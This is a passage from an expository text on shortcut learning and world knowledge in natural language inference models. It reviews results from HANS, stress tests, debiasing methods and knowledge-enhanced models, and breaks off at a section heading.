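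Test accuracy can hardly detect this mistake if pairs like the second one are rare. Let f be a rule that gives the recorded label for every pair. Let g be the same rule with one change: it answers entailment whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. For a pair x drawn from the same source as the test set,

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

because the two rules can only score differently on pairs where they disagree. If they never disagree, no test set from that source can tell them apart, however large it is.

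In MultiNLI, f and g almost never disagree. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found only 261 exceptions to the word-overlap rule among 392,702 training pairs. At that rate, f and g would disagree on six or seven of the 9,815 pairs in the development set (0.07%). Chance variation in which pairs are sampled for the set moves a score of 84% by about 0.4 points, several times more than these disagreements could.

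Training cannot distinguish the rules either, since the loss also depends only on pairs from that source. The data fit more than one rule, so something else decides which one the model learns. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built training examples that fit two rules equally well. Each example had two input numbers, y − 2 and y + 2, and the answer y, so "add 2 to the first" and "subtract 2 from the second" were both always right. After fine-tuning on these examples, Llama 3.1 8B was given inputs on which the rules differ, such as 17 and 5. It followed the first rule 65% of the time (answering 19) and the second 35% (answering 3).

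When a model learns a rule like g, researchers call it shortcut learning. To detect a shortcut, they need a challenge set of items on which the shortcut and the intended relation give different labels.

### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built such a set, called HANS, to test for three shortcuts. Each one after the first is a special case of the one above it in this table, so each count of MultiNLI pairs includes the pairs counted in the rows below it.

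| Shortcut: the premise entails | Premise and hypothesis for which it fails | MultiNLI pairs that fit it | Pairs that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words (lexical overlap) | The doctor was paid by the actor. The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | The doctor near the actor danced. The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| any complete phrase in its grammatical structure (constituent) | If the artist slept, the actor ran. The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

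A model may not learn much even from the 261 exceptions. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them with a second shortcut, based on negation.

For each shortcut, the team wrote five templates whose hypotheses follow from the premise and five whose hypotheses don't. A program filled each template with 1,000 combinations of words, giving 30,000 pairs. The team chose nouns and verbs that stay plausible when subject and object are swapped, so that a model couldn't reject a hypothesis for being implausible, as it could with "The book read the student". HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so an answer of neutral or contradiction counts as non-entailment.

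The table compares four models trained on MultiNLI. DA matches words across the two sentences and ignores their order, ESIM reads the words in order, SPINN follows a parse tree, and the fourth is BERT. All four were nearly always right when the correct answer was entailment. The last three columns show their accuracy when the correct answer was not entailment, averaged over the five templates for each shortcut. All figures are percentages.

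| Model | MultiNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77.3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67.0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| BERT | 84.1 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Guessing would score 50%. DA was bound to fail when the subject and object were swapped, because it doesn't use word order and so can't distinguish the two sentences. BERT also got all 1,000 swapped pairs wrong, even though it receives word order and other researchers had shown that it makes verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects.

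### One hundred copies of BERT

That zero came from a single training run. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, differing only in the random starting weights of the new output layer and the order of the training examples.

| Accuracy (%) | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
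|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS lexical overlap, entailed | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| HANS lexical overlap, not entailed | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| – with a passive premise | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The MultiNLI scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer one copy to another, yet some copies accepted every swapped pair and others rejected most of them. The best run, at 55%, could often detect when word order mattered. Chance doesn't explain that score, because the same run also got at least 93% of the entailed items right.

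What BERT learns about word order from MultiNLI therefore varies between training runs. The data and the pretrained network allowed a range of rules, and which one each copy learned depended on chance. Still, every copy failed on passives, and none scored above 14% on the non-entailed subsequence items. Many claims in this field rest on one training run, and they may not hold for others.

The copies that did well and those that did badly also seem to be different kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that later work found them in separate basins of the loss landscape, which are regions of good parameter settings separated by worse ones. Once training settles in one basin, little pushes it towards the other, because both fit MultiNLI about equally well.

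### Stress tests

HANS tests shortcuts that its makers had guessed in advance. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) instead started with a sample of MultiNLI pairs that a leading model had got wrong. They attributed 29% of the errors to misleading word overlap, 13% to negation words and 12% to missing world knowledge. They then made large test sets that provoke such errors, mostly by adding phrases that can't change the label.

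| Change to the pair | Leading model (%) | Range for six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 63.5–74.2 |
| "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 47.2 | 47.2–58.3 |
| "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 39.5 | 39.5–52.4 |
| "and true is true" added five times to the premise | 48.2 | 48.0–63.7 |
| A misspelt word in the hypothesis | 51.1 | 51.1–68.3 |
| New pairs about quantities | 21.2 | 21.2–31.3 |

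The model that did best on ordinary pairs did worst on four of the five tests.

It is less clear what the tests measure. Naik and her co-authors expected the second phrase to make models answer "contradiction" more often because it contains "not". Contradiction answers didn't increase, but neutral ones did, apparently because the added words lowered the overlap between the sentences. The test therefore mostly measured the models' reliance on word overlap rather than on negation.

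*Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019) proposed diagnosing why a model fails a challenge set by fine-tuning it on a few of the set's own examples and testing it again. If the model recovers and keeps its accuracy on the original data, the original training data probably lacked such examples. If it doesn't recover, the model probably has a weakness. If it recovers but gets worse on the original data, the two datasets conflict in some way. With 100 examples, the ESIM model closed over 90% of the gap between its original and challenge accuracy on the tests that add a phrase to the hypothesis. It hardly improved on misspellings. On quantities it closed the whole gap, but its MultiNLI accuracy fell. The paper also found that three simple rules solve over 80% of the quantity set without any arithmetic.

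A model that recovers quickly after retraining may only have learned to ignore one phrase. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple network with "and false is not true" added to copies of its training pairs, which raised its accuracy on the test with that phrase from 51% to 69%. When they changed the phrase in the test to "green is not red", the retrained network scored 49%.

### From one NLI dataset to another

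Like adding odd phrases, testing a model on a different NLI corpus takes it outside its training distribution. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on one corpus and tested them on another. Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average.

That average compares scores on different test sets, some of which are harder than others. Their results also allow a fairer comparison, which holds the test set fixed and changes only the training data:

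| Model | Test set | Trained on the same corpus (%) | Trained on the other corpus (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, not pretrained beyond word vectors | MultiNLI | 73.1 | 55.7 | 17.4 |
| BiLSTM | SNLI | 86.1 | 63.8 | 22.3 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 84.0 | 75.5 | 8.5 |
| BERT | SNLI | 90.4 | 80.4 | 10.0 |

SNLI and MultiNLI share their labels and nearly all of their instructions, so a model trained on one should lose little accuracy on the other if it has learned the intended relation. Pretraining only halved the drop in accuracy.

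On SICK, the older dataset built by rule, BERT scored 56.9% after training on SNLI and 55.0% after training on MultiNLI, no better than a program that always answers neutral. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut because the datasets define the labels differently. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis note that SICK seems to use a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the one used in logic. A model that correctly applied SNLI's convention that both captions describe the same photo would therefore lose marks on SICK.

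### Unfamiliar sentences or a missing concept

Some of the HANS sentences are strange. Few people would write "The tourists by the actor called the authors", and most readers have to reread "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager". A model might fail on such sentences because its training data contained none like them, even if it can distinguish visiting someone from being visited.

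People find HANS hard too. Crowdworkers got 76% of a sample right, against 92% for MultiNLI in an earlier study, while three linguists got 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on entailed items (75%) and non-entailed items (77%), whereas nearly all the models' mistakes were on non-entailed items. Difficulty alone doesn't explain that pattern, and some of the sentences, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", are quite ordinary.

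Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, consider two hypotheses. Either BERT did not learn the grammar it needed in pretraining, or it learned the grammar but did not learn from MultiNLI that grammar matters for inference. If the second is right, training on a few examples of one construction should teach BERT to use the grammar, and its performance should improve on other constructions too.

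"Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics" added training pairs made by swapping the subject and object of MultiNLI sentences. In one pair, the premise was "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", the hypothesis was "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the label was neutral. The paper tested sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs. With 101, BERT got 53% of the swapped pairs in HANS right, and with 405, about 0.1% of the training set, it got them all right. The largest set raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on all the HANS word-overlap items whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, while MultiNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

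The benefit spread to items with prepositional phrases, where accuracy rose from 41% to 89% even though none of the added pairs was made to teach them. Accuracy on passives reached only 13%, so BERT may really have lacked the grammar for those. Shuffling the words of some pairs and giving them random labels didn't help, which suggests that BERT needed to see how word order affects meaning, not just that overlap can mislead.

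This result reflects well on the models but weakens the argument that high accuracy shows knowledge. BERT had learned during pretraining to tell who visited whom, but nearly 400,000 NLI examples did not make it use that ability, whereas a few hundred better-chosen examples did.

### Training against a known shortcut

Another remedy leaves the data alone and changes the loss. In product-of-experts training, a second, deliberately crude model takes the blame for the shortcut. For word overlap, and with the labels reduced to entailment and non-entailment, it could work like this:

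1. Train a crude model that sees only whether the premise contains all the hypothesis's words. Call its probability of entailment b, and keep the model fixed from then on.
2. For each training pair, take the main model's own probability of entailment, m, and combine the two: p = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − m)).
3. Compute the loss from p and the recorded label, and adjust only the main model.
4. Discard the crude model and use m alone for new pairs.

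MultiNLI's counts show why this works. Of the 2,419 pairs with full overlap, 2,158 are entailments, so b is 0.892 for all of them. Suppose the main model starts with m at 0.5, which makes p 0.892 as well. Each entailed pair then pushes the main model's score for entailment up by 1 − p, or 0.108, and each of the 261 exceptions pushes it down by 0.892. Both totals are 233, so they cancel, and the main model learns nothing from overlap as such. In ordinary training each pair would push by 0.5, for a total of 1,079 up and 131 down.

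The method depends on exceptions. If overlap always went with entailment in the training data, no examples would contradict the overlap rule. The method also makes the main model give up a clue that is right nine times in ten on ordinary pairs. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports a similar trade-off for a related method, which trains BERT further on the examples that a simpler model keeps getting wrong. BERT improved on HANS but became slightly less accurate on MultiNLI.

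Someone also has to identify the shortcut first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) try to automate this step in *UNMASK*. A language model proposes surface patterns, written as small true-or-false programs, and statistical tests keep those that are associated with one label. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and the pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's prediction shifts. BERT trained on MultiNLI relied on nine of ten candidate patterns and RoBERTa on six. Retraining on data balanced for these patterns raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points. The method can't remove a shortcut that the language model doesn't propose.

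### Newer models

Most of the scores above come from studies published between 2018 and 2020, and larger or better pretrained models soon scored higher. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) suggests that RoBERTa beats BERT on HANS because it learns more from the few counterexamples in MultiNLI. The study counted 727 HANS-like examples there, 85% of which concern lexical overlap, and RoBERTa made most of its gains in that category. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) found transformer-based models more robust on some stress tests but still easily misled by added negation words.

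Models without NLI fine-tuning have since overtaken them. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS with no examples in the prompt, while BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI scored 52% and answered "entailment" for 95% of the items. Madaan and colleagues found almost no HANS text in the data they used for pretraining at Meta, so if GPT-4o's training data was similar, it probably hadn't memorised the answers.

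A model's overall HANS score can still rise without better understanding. When Min, Yang and Wein added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MultiNLI. The diagrams exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model reject entailment more often. That helps on HANS, where models tend to accept entailment too often.

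In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from test pairs. OLMo 3 32B kept 70% of its above-chance performance on MultiNLI and only 19% on ANLI. To rule out memorization, they had new pairs written about recent events, some in MultiNLI's style and some without its usual giveaways. All eight language models they tested kept more of their performance on the pairs in MultiNLI's style. So clues in that style are still enough for today's models to get many labels right. This doesn't show that the models rely on those clues when the nouns are present.

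### From performance to competence

Each of these tests can catch a model that uses a particular wrong rule, but passing them all doesn't show that the model uses the right one. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) call a model competent at a rule only if it is right on every problem the rule covers, at every size and in every equivalent wording. A finite test can refute competence in this sense but can't establish it.

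Their example is simpler than NLI. The model reads a list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and answers whether one person is in front of another. A second version of each problem reverses the wording of some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the list. With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original problems right, but got both versions right only 56.8% of the time. GPT-5.4, reasoning at high effort, scored over 99% on both versions for lines of up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94% on the original version and 65% on the second.

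Scoring matched versions together is a stricter test than average accuracy, and it would suit NLI well. A model can still pass by using a shortcut, as Jiang and Zhai acknowledge about their own problems. The question always concerns the two people at the ends of the line, and the person at the front appears in only one statement. A model can find that statement, ignore the other thousand and answer correctly every time without working out the order of the line.

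## World knowledge: what the task needs, what trained models have and where it came from

A model that relies on word overlap needs no facts about the world, and a careful reader can label many items without them too. In *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, LoBue and Yates (2011) went through the 600 pairs of the fifth RTE challenge to find out how often the labels depend on such facts. They set aside every pair labelled "unknown", RTE's name for neutral, and every pair that a reader could settle mostly with grammar, synonyms and more general words, or by working out which phrases refer to the same thing. That left 108 pairs, or 18%. The true share is probably higher, since a neutral label can depend on knowledge too.

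One of the two researchers then spent more than three months writing a proof for each pair, a step-by-step sketch of how a reader could get from the text to the label. In one pair, the text reports that Nadya Suleman gave birth to octuplets in January, and that four of them are now at home with her six other children. The hypothesis is that she has 14 children. The proof is short:

1. Octuplets are eight children (a definition).
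2. 8 + 6 = 14 (arithmetic).
3. So Suleman has 14 children.

The number words in the text are misleading, because four and six make ten. The reader must get the eight from the word "octuplets" and assume that the four babies who aren't at home are alive, an assumption the proof leaves out.

The proofs used 221 facts, and LoBue and Yates sorted 215 of them into 20 categories. Five students who knew nothing about the field then sorted the facts independently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68. These were the seven largest categories:

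| Category | Share of the facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 16.5% | Sydney is in Australia |
| Relations with only one possible value | 8.7% | A person has only one father |
| Definitions | 7.8% | A "seat" holds one person |
| Preconditions | 7.1% | Naturalized citizens were born somewhere else |
| Support and opposition | 6.6% | People support what they found |
| Arithmetic | 6.1% | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people |
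| Membership | 5.2% | A minister is part of the government |

Only about 40% of the facts were of the kinds that researchers had usually collected in databases. LoBue and Yates acknowledge that a different proof of the same label might need different facts. Some of the facts are also arguably about English rather than the world, since eight is part of what "octuplets" means.

A single inference often requires several facts. Clark (2018), in *What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge?*, analysed about 20 pairs from the same challenge. One text describes three bombings in less than a week. Ten people died in Babel province, south of Baghdad, more than 30 died "in the capital", and an unstated number died in Abu Ghraib. The hypothesis is that three bombings in Iraq killed more than 40 people. The sum is easy, but the text never mentions Iraq. The reader has to place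 all three attacks there, partly by assuming that a province south of Baghdad is in the same country. The direction alone doesn't establish this, because Saudi Arabia is also south of Baghdad.

Knowledge can also block an inference that the wording suggests. In another pair, the price cap for a text message sent from abroad falls from about 29 cents, and the cap for a phone call falls from 46 cents. The hypothesis is "A roaming text cost 46 euro cents". Clark's own program answered yes because it found all the right words in the text. A reader who knows that a cap is an upper limit can tell the answer is no.

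### Which knowledge a reader may assume

One of LoBue and Yates's categories, which they call omniscience, contains no facts about the world. In one example, the text states that Fitzpatrick pleaded guilty to fraud and to making a false report. The hypothesis is that he is accused of robbery, and the label is contradiction. Nothing in the text rules out a robbery charge, so the label is right only if the reader assumes that the text mentions every charge. About 3% of the statements in the proofs were assumptions of this kind.

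That assumption is part of an evidential standard because it treats silence as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the writer was to mention a robbery charge. If a reader starts with a 10% chance that there was a charge, and the writer would have reported it 90% of the time, the text's silence lowers the chance to 0.01/0.91, or about 1%. If the text is a short excerpt that would have included the charge only half the time, the chance falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If a contradiction requires 95% confidence that the hypothesis is false, the first text contradicts the hypothesis and the second is neutral, even though their words are the same.

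Annotators were also inconsistent about which facts a reader may bring, as in PASCAL's items about mad cow disease and Nirvana. The mad cow item expects readers to know the disease's long name. Zaenen and colleagues pointed out that "BSE" can also stand for the Bombay Stock Exchange or breast self-examination, so a reader must also know already that bovine spongiform encephalopathy is a disease. In another item, the annotators accepted that Wal-Mart "is sued for sexual discrimination" follows from female employees' claim that it had kept them out of management for being women, which takes some knowledge of employment law. A model can't learn a consistent rule about admissible knowledge from such inconsistent labels.

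### Facts in Adversarial NLI

ANLI's writers were free to use any knowledge that might fool a model. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela tagged all 3,200 pairs in ANLI's development sets with the kinds of inference they need. An expert applied a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to reach the label. In each round, 58 to 64% of the pairs received a "reasoning" tag, which covers common facts, judgements of plausibility, and knowledge of what contains what. About 19% of the pairs in the first round and 25% in the later rounds needed common facts.

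A second expert tagged 300 of the pairs again and agreed with the first on 91% of decisions about the finer tags. Most of those tags are rare, so agreement would be high even by chance. If two people each gave a tag to a random 5% of pairs, they would agree 90.5% of the time.

Some of these facts go out of date. One text describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 remake of a 1978 film, and the hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. The label is entailment because the writer wrote it in 2019. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses today's date will get the item wrong.

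The same study tested five models fine-tuned on SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI and a fact-checking dataset. Pairs that need common facts remained hard for them, even though such pairs are frequent. Some of that difficulty is expected because similar models had already misclassified all of these pairs.

Estimates of the share of MultiNLI errors caused by missing knowledge vary widely. Naik and colleagues attributed 12% of the errors to it for the model they studied. Bauer, Deng and Bansal (2021), in *ERNIE-NLI*, read 40 of BERT's errors from each genre and judged that at least half required outside knowledge. But they counted paraphrases, such as "the Golden years" for retirement, which others might call vocabulary.

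### Changing one word

An error on an ordinary test item can have many causes. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) tested knowledge more directly in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by changing one word or short phrase in the premise. For example, they changed "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar", which contradicts the premise under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe one scene. All the new words also occurred in the training set, so unseen words couldn't explain a model's errors. Three crowdworkers checked each of the 8,193 pairs.

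Glockner and colleagues tested three networks that learned only from pretrained word vectors and SNLI. They also tested KIM, which is the ESIM network with added information from WordNet, a database that records which words are synonyms, opposites, or more general and more specific terms. Their last system was a simple program that looks up the two words in WordNet and ignores the rest of the sentence. The last row of this table follows from their counts of each label. All figures are percentages.

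| | SNLI test set | One-word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention (DA) | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| WordNet lookup | – | 85.8 |
| People (estimate) | 87.7 | 94.1 |
| Always answering "contradiction" | 33.0 | 87.4 |

WordNet added only 0.7 points on SNLI's own test set but 17.9 on the new one, so this kind of knowledge hardly helps on SNLI's test set. But so many of the new set's correct answers are "contradiction" that a program that always gave that answer would beat every system in the table. The low scores show that the networks often answered "entailment" when two sentences were nearly identical, but we can't tell from them how many of the word relations the networks knew.

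Accuracy on separate kinds of words is more informative:

| Words changed | ESIM (%) | KIM (%) | WordNet lookup (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours (red, blue) | 96.1 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Rooms (kitchen, bathroom) | 69.4 | 77.6 | 89.9 |
| Countries (Mexico, Peru) | 25.4 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Planets (Mars, Venus) | 3.3 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| Synonyms (happy, joyful) | 99.7 | 92.1 | 70.5 |

ESIM distinguished a red shirt from a blue one but usually treated Mars and Venus as interchangeable. Photo captions often mention colours but almost never mention planets. ESIM's near-perfect score on synonyms probably reflects word overlap again, since the correct label for those pairs is "entailment".

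The lookup program got all 60 planet pairs right, so WordNet contains the relevant relations, yet KIM got only 5% right. Access to a fact evidently didn't guarantee that the network would use it.

ESIM learned some of these relations from SNLI. Its accuracy on a pair of words was 40% if the pair had never appeared in that order in a training example labeled contradiction, 71% if it had appeared one to four times, 91% for five to nine times, and 98.5% for a hundred or more. A network can therefore learn from NLI labels that two words exclude each other, but it learns this one pair at a time. Part of the trend may also come from word frequency, because the pairs that writers often contrast tend to be common words.

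The pretrained word vectors can even lead a model to the wrong answer. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and "Mexico" and "Peru" occur in very similar contexts. DA, which never adjusts its vectors, scored 46% on contradicting pairs whose vectors were moderately similar and 20% on those whose vectors were nearly the same.

### Swapping the two words

A model that has learned that sunset and sunrise are opposites should recognize the contradiction whichever sentence each word appears in. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, tested this by taking SNLI contradictions with an antonym in each sentence and swapping the two words, which left every pair a contradiction. The DA model's accuracy stayed at 94.6%, and ESIM's fell only from 97.0% to 93.3%.

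However, most of the swapped word pairs had occurred in SNLI's training data. DA got 567 of 580 right when the new order had appeared there, but only 20 of 40 when it hadn't. ESIM got 60% of those 40 right. The networks had apparently learned that "sunset" in the premise and "sunrise" in the hypothesis go with contradiction, without learning that the relation works both ways.

The networks also tended to give an altered pair the same label as the original. In one example, the premise is that a girl hugs her brother on a footbridge, and the hypothesis is that a pair of siblings are on a bridge. Swapping "footbridge" and "bridge" changes the label from entailment to neutral, because the bridge in the premise might not be a footbridge. When swapping a general and a specific word changed the label, ESIM scored 32% and DA 51%.

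Unlike antonyms, pairs of general and specific words were no harder for the networks when their order was new. ESIM scored 69% and DA 78% on those pairs, slightly more than on the whole sample. Sanchez Carmona and colleagues suggest that the networks inferred these relations from pretrained word vectors. This is plausible, but a third network, whose vectors started out random, also did no worse on new orders than on the rest, though it scored only 56%. The sample probably had only 36 pairs, since all the published scores on it are multiples of 1/36.

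A model can also have the right fact and apply it in the wrong direction. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) replaced a noun in SNLI sentences with a more general or more specific one. After training on SNLI, BERT scored 94.4% on these pairs, so it had facts such as "flowers are plants". They then used sentences with "not", which reverses the inference. "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers", but the reverse doesn't hold. BERT scored 2.2% on these sentences because it applied its facts as if "not" were absent.

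SNLI has few examples that could teach a model to do otherwise, since only 38 of its pairs have a negation in both sentences. MultiNLI has about 18,000 such pairs, but adding it to the training data hardly changed the result, perhaps because few of those pairs depend on how a general word relates to a specific one.

### Pretraining or inference training

BERT did far better than the older networks on Glockner's one-word changes. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (2019) reports 92.2% for the smaller BERT and 94.2% for the larger one. Both beat KIM and the program that always answers "contradiction". BERT had no word database, so its advantage came from another source.

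*Several Experiments on Investigating Pretraining and Knowledge-Enhanced Models for Natural Language Inference* (2019) compared models that had all trained on SNLI. BERT, GPT and KIM all did well on the one-word changes. The study concludes that pretraining on unlabelled text gave BERT and GPT the kind of knowledge that KIM takes from WordNet. But pretraining didn't supply all of it. *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2019) found that adding word relations from an outside source still improved BERT a little, and brought it to human level on this test.

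Such comparisons hold the NLI data fixed and vary the pretraining, but they also vary the network, since BERT is much larger than ESIM and has a different design. Geiger and colleagues kept the design fixed and removed each kind of training in turn. They fine-tuned every version on some of their sentences with "not" and tested it on others that used different nouns, where guessing would score 50%. To succeed, a model had to learn from the examples that "not" reverses the inference and apply this to nouns whose relation it had learned elsewhere.

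| Earlier training | ESIM (%) | BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and SNLI | 96.2 | 90.0 |
| Pretraining only | 98.0 | 96.7 |
| Neither | 35.5 | 62.3 |
| SNLI only | not tested | not tested |

The only pretrained part of ESIM was its word vectors, and they were enough. Both networks scored higher without training on SNLI, so that training added nothing. Their lower scores with it don't show that SNLI did harm, because the team chose the SNLI-trained versions partly for how well they still did on SNLI.

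The experiment shows that BERT and ESIM could get these word relations from pretraining, without SNLI. It didn't test whether a network that started from random weights could have learned them from SNLI's half a million pairs, which matters for premise 4, the claim that models learned what they use from the NLI training. Glockner's results suggest that such a network could have learned the relations that SNLI repeats often.

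### Teaching the rule and supplying the fact

Some inferences need a rule that works for any names. For example, if Dave has only visited Israel, then he hasn't visited Russia. Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, wrote thousands of such pairs, with entirely different people and places in the test set than in the training set. Models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI did poorly at first. After a few minutes of further training, a BERT model mastered the rules and kept its accuracy on those two datasets.

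Facts don't spread from one example to the next like this. Nobody can work out that a pangolin is an animal from the fact that a banana is a fruit. Rozen, Amar and colleagues (2021), in *Teach the Rules, Provide the Facts*, therefore built a model, InferBert, that learns the rule in training and looks up the fact when it needs it. Given the premise "Bob saw a pangolin" and the hypothesis "Bob saw an animal", it works like this:

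1. A program searches a database and finds that "animal" is a more general term for "pangolin".
2. After BERT's first layer, the model adds one vector at the position of "pangolin" and another at "animal". The two vectors mark the specific and general ends of the relation and are the same for every pair of words.
3. The remaining layers process the marked sentences and choose a label.

Training adjusts the vectors and the network, so the model can learn what usually follows when two words carry these marks, without having to store anything about pangolins.

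Rozen and colleagues tested four relations, with 660 to 960 training pairs for each. One version of the test used entities that were absent from training, and a second used entities that appeared in training. KnowBert, a competing model, stores a vector for each of about 470,000 entities rather than marking relations. All results are percentages.

| Relation | BERT, seen | BERT, new | KnowBert, seen | KnowBert, new | InferBert, seen | InferBert, new |
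|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General term (jay, bird) | 64.7 | 65.7 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| US state (Baytown, Texas) | 77.6 | 68.3 | 83.5 | 69.1 | 83.3 | 83.9 |
| Colour (banana, yellow) | 62.2 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 59.1 | 77.2 | 72.0 |
| Company's country (Emporis, Germany) | 70.6 | 69.1 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 86.9 | 88.9 |

KnowBert's sources covered every entity in the tests of general terms and US states, but it still lost 14 points on places it had not seen in examples of the inference. It seems to have learned what being in Texas implies about particular towns, while InferBert learned what it implies about towns in general.

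The marks may also have given InferBert a shortcut. For the premise "These forms will be posted on Emporis website", workers wrote three hypotheses that mentioned Germany, where Emporis is based, one for each label. Rozen and colleagues then replaced Germany with France, and all three new hypotheses were neutral. The database connects Emporis with Germany but not with France, so the marks appear only in the first three pairs. A model can therefore get all three France pairs right by answering "neutral" whenever there are no marks. InferBert's scores can't show how much it relied on this shortcut.

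The results show that supplying a fact is different from teaching an inference, and that MultiNLI did neither very well for these relations. When Rozen and colleagues searched MultiNLI for pairs that depend on locations, they found them in less than 0.05% of the data, so the dataset can hardly teach a model the geography of Texas.

### Adding knowledge that favours one label

Bauer and colleagues varied the knowledge they gave to one model. They started from ERNIE, a version of BERT that receives vectors for facts from a knowledge base. ERNIE had done no better than BERT on MultiNLI. In their version, a program looked for related words in the premise and hypothesis, such as "sugar" and "cream", and marked each relation as positive or negative for entailment. A network then turned each relation into a vector.

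| Knowledge supplied | Contradiction (%) | Neutral (%) | Entailment (%) | All pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts (the original ERNIE) | 85.9 | 83.7 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| Mostly positive relations | 85.3 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| Equally many positive and negative | 86.5 | 85.2 | 80.0 | 83.7 |

Supplying more positive relations made the model better at recognizing entailments and slightly worse at recognizing contradictions. Supplying a balanced mix had roughly the opposite effect. Bauer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model uses the polarity of the knowledge. But a model that simply became more likely to answer "entailment" would also get more entailments right, and with more positive relations, every type of error that increased was a wrong answer of "entailment". The added knowledge may have changed the model's threshold for answering "entailment" more than its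 grasp of the facts.

The marking was also crude, since it counted relations like "not capable of" and "does not have the property" as positive. The overall gains of 0.8 and 0.3 points are small and come from single training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained a hundred copies of BERT on identical data, and the copies differed by up to 1.2 points on MultiNLI.

### An experiment that would isolate the labels

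To measure what NLI labels teach about a particular fact, researchers could remove every training pair that depends on it and see what the model loses. Suppose the fact is that milk sours in warm weather. They would train three copies of the same network:

- Copy A trains on the full NLI dataset, including the pairs about sour milk.
- Copy B trains on the same dataset with other pairs in place of those about sour milk.
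- Copy C trains like copy B, but also reads the sentences about sour milk as ordinary text, without labels.

All three copies would learn the task's format and roughly where the labellers drew the line between entailment and neutral. If Acc is a copy's accuracy on new items that need the fact, then Acc(A) − Acc(B) is what the removed pairs contributed to accuracy, and Acc(A) − Acc(C) is the part of that contribution due to their labels rather than their sentences.

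The researchers would run the whole experiment from both a pretrained network and random weights, repeating each run several times. They would also test what the model knows about milk outside NLI, for example by having it complete a sentence about a warm kitchen. A copy that improves only on NLI items may have learned just a shortcut.

Existing results suggest that the labels would probably make a large difference to a model that starts from random numbers, at least for facts that the dataset repeats often, but would probably add little to a pretrained model for common facts like this one. An invented fact, such as the diet of an imaginary animal, would be a fairer test of whether a pretrained model can learn anything about the world from labels, because no pretraining text could have contained it.

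### Knowing the facts and misjudging the inference

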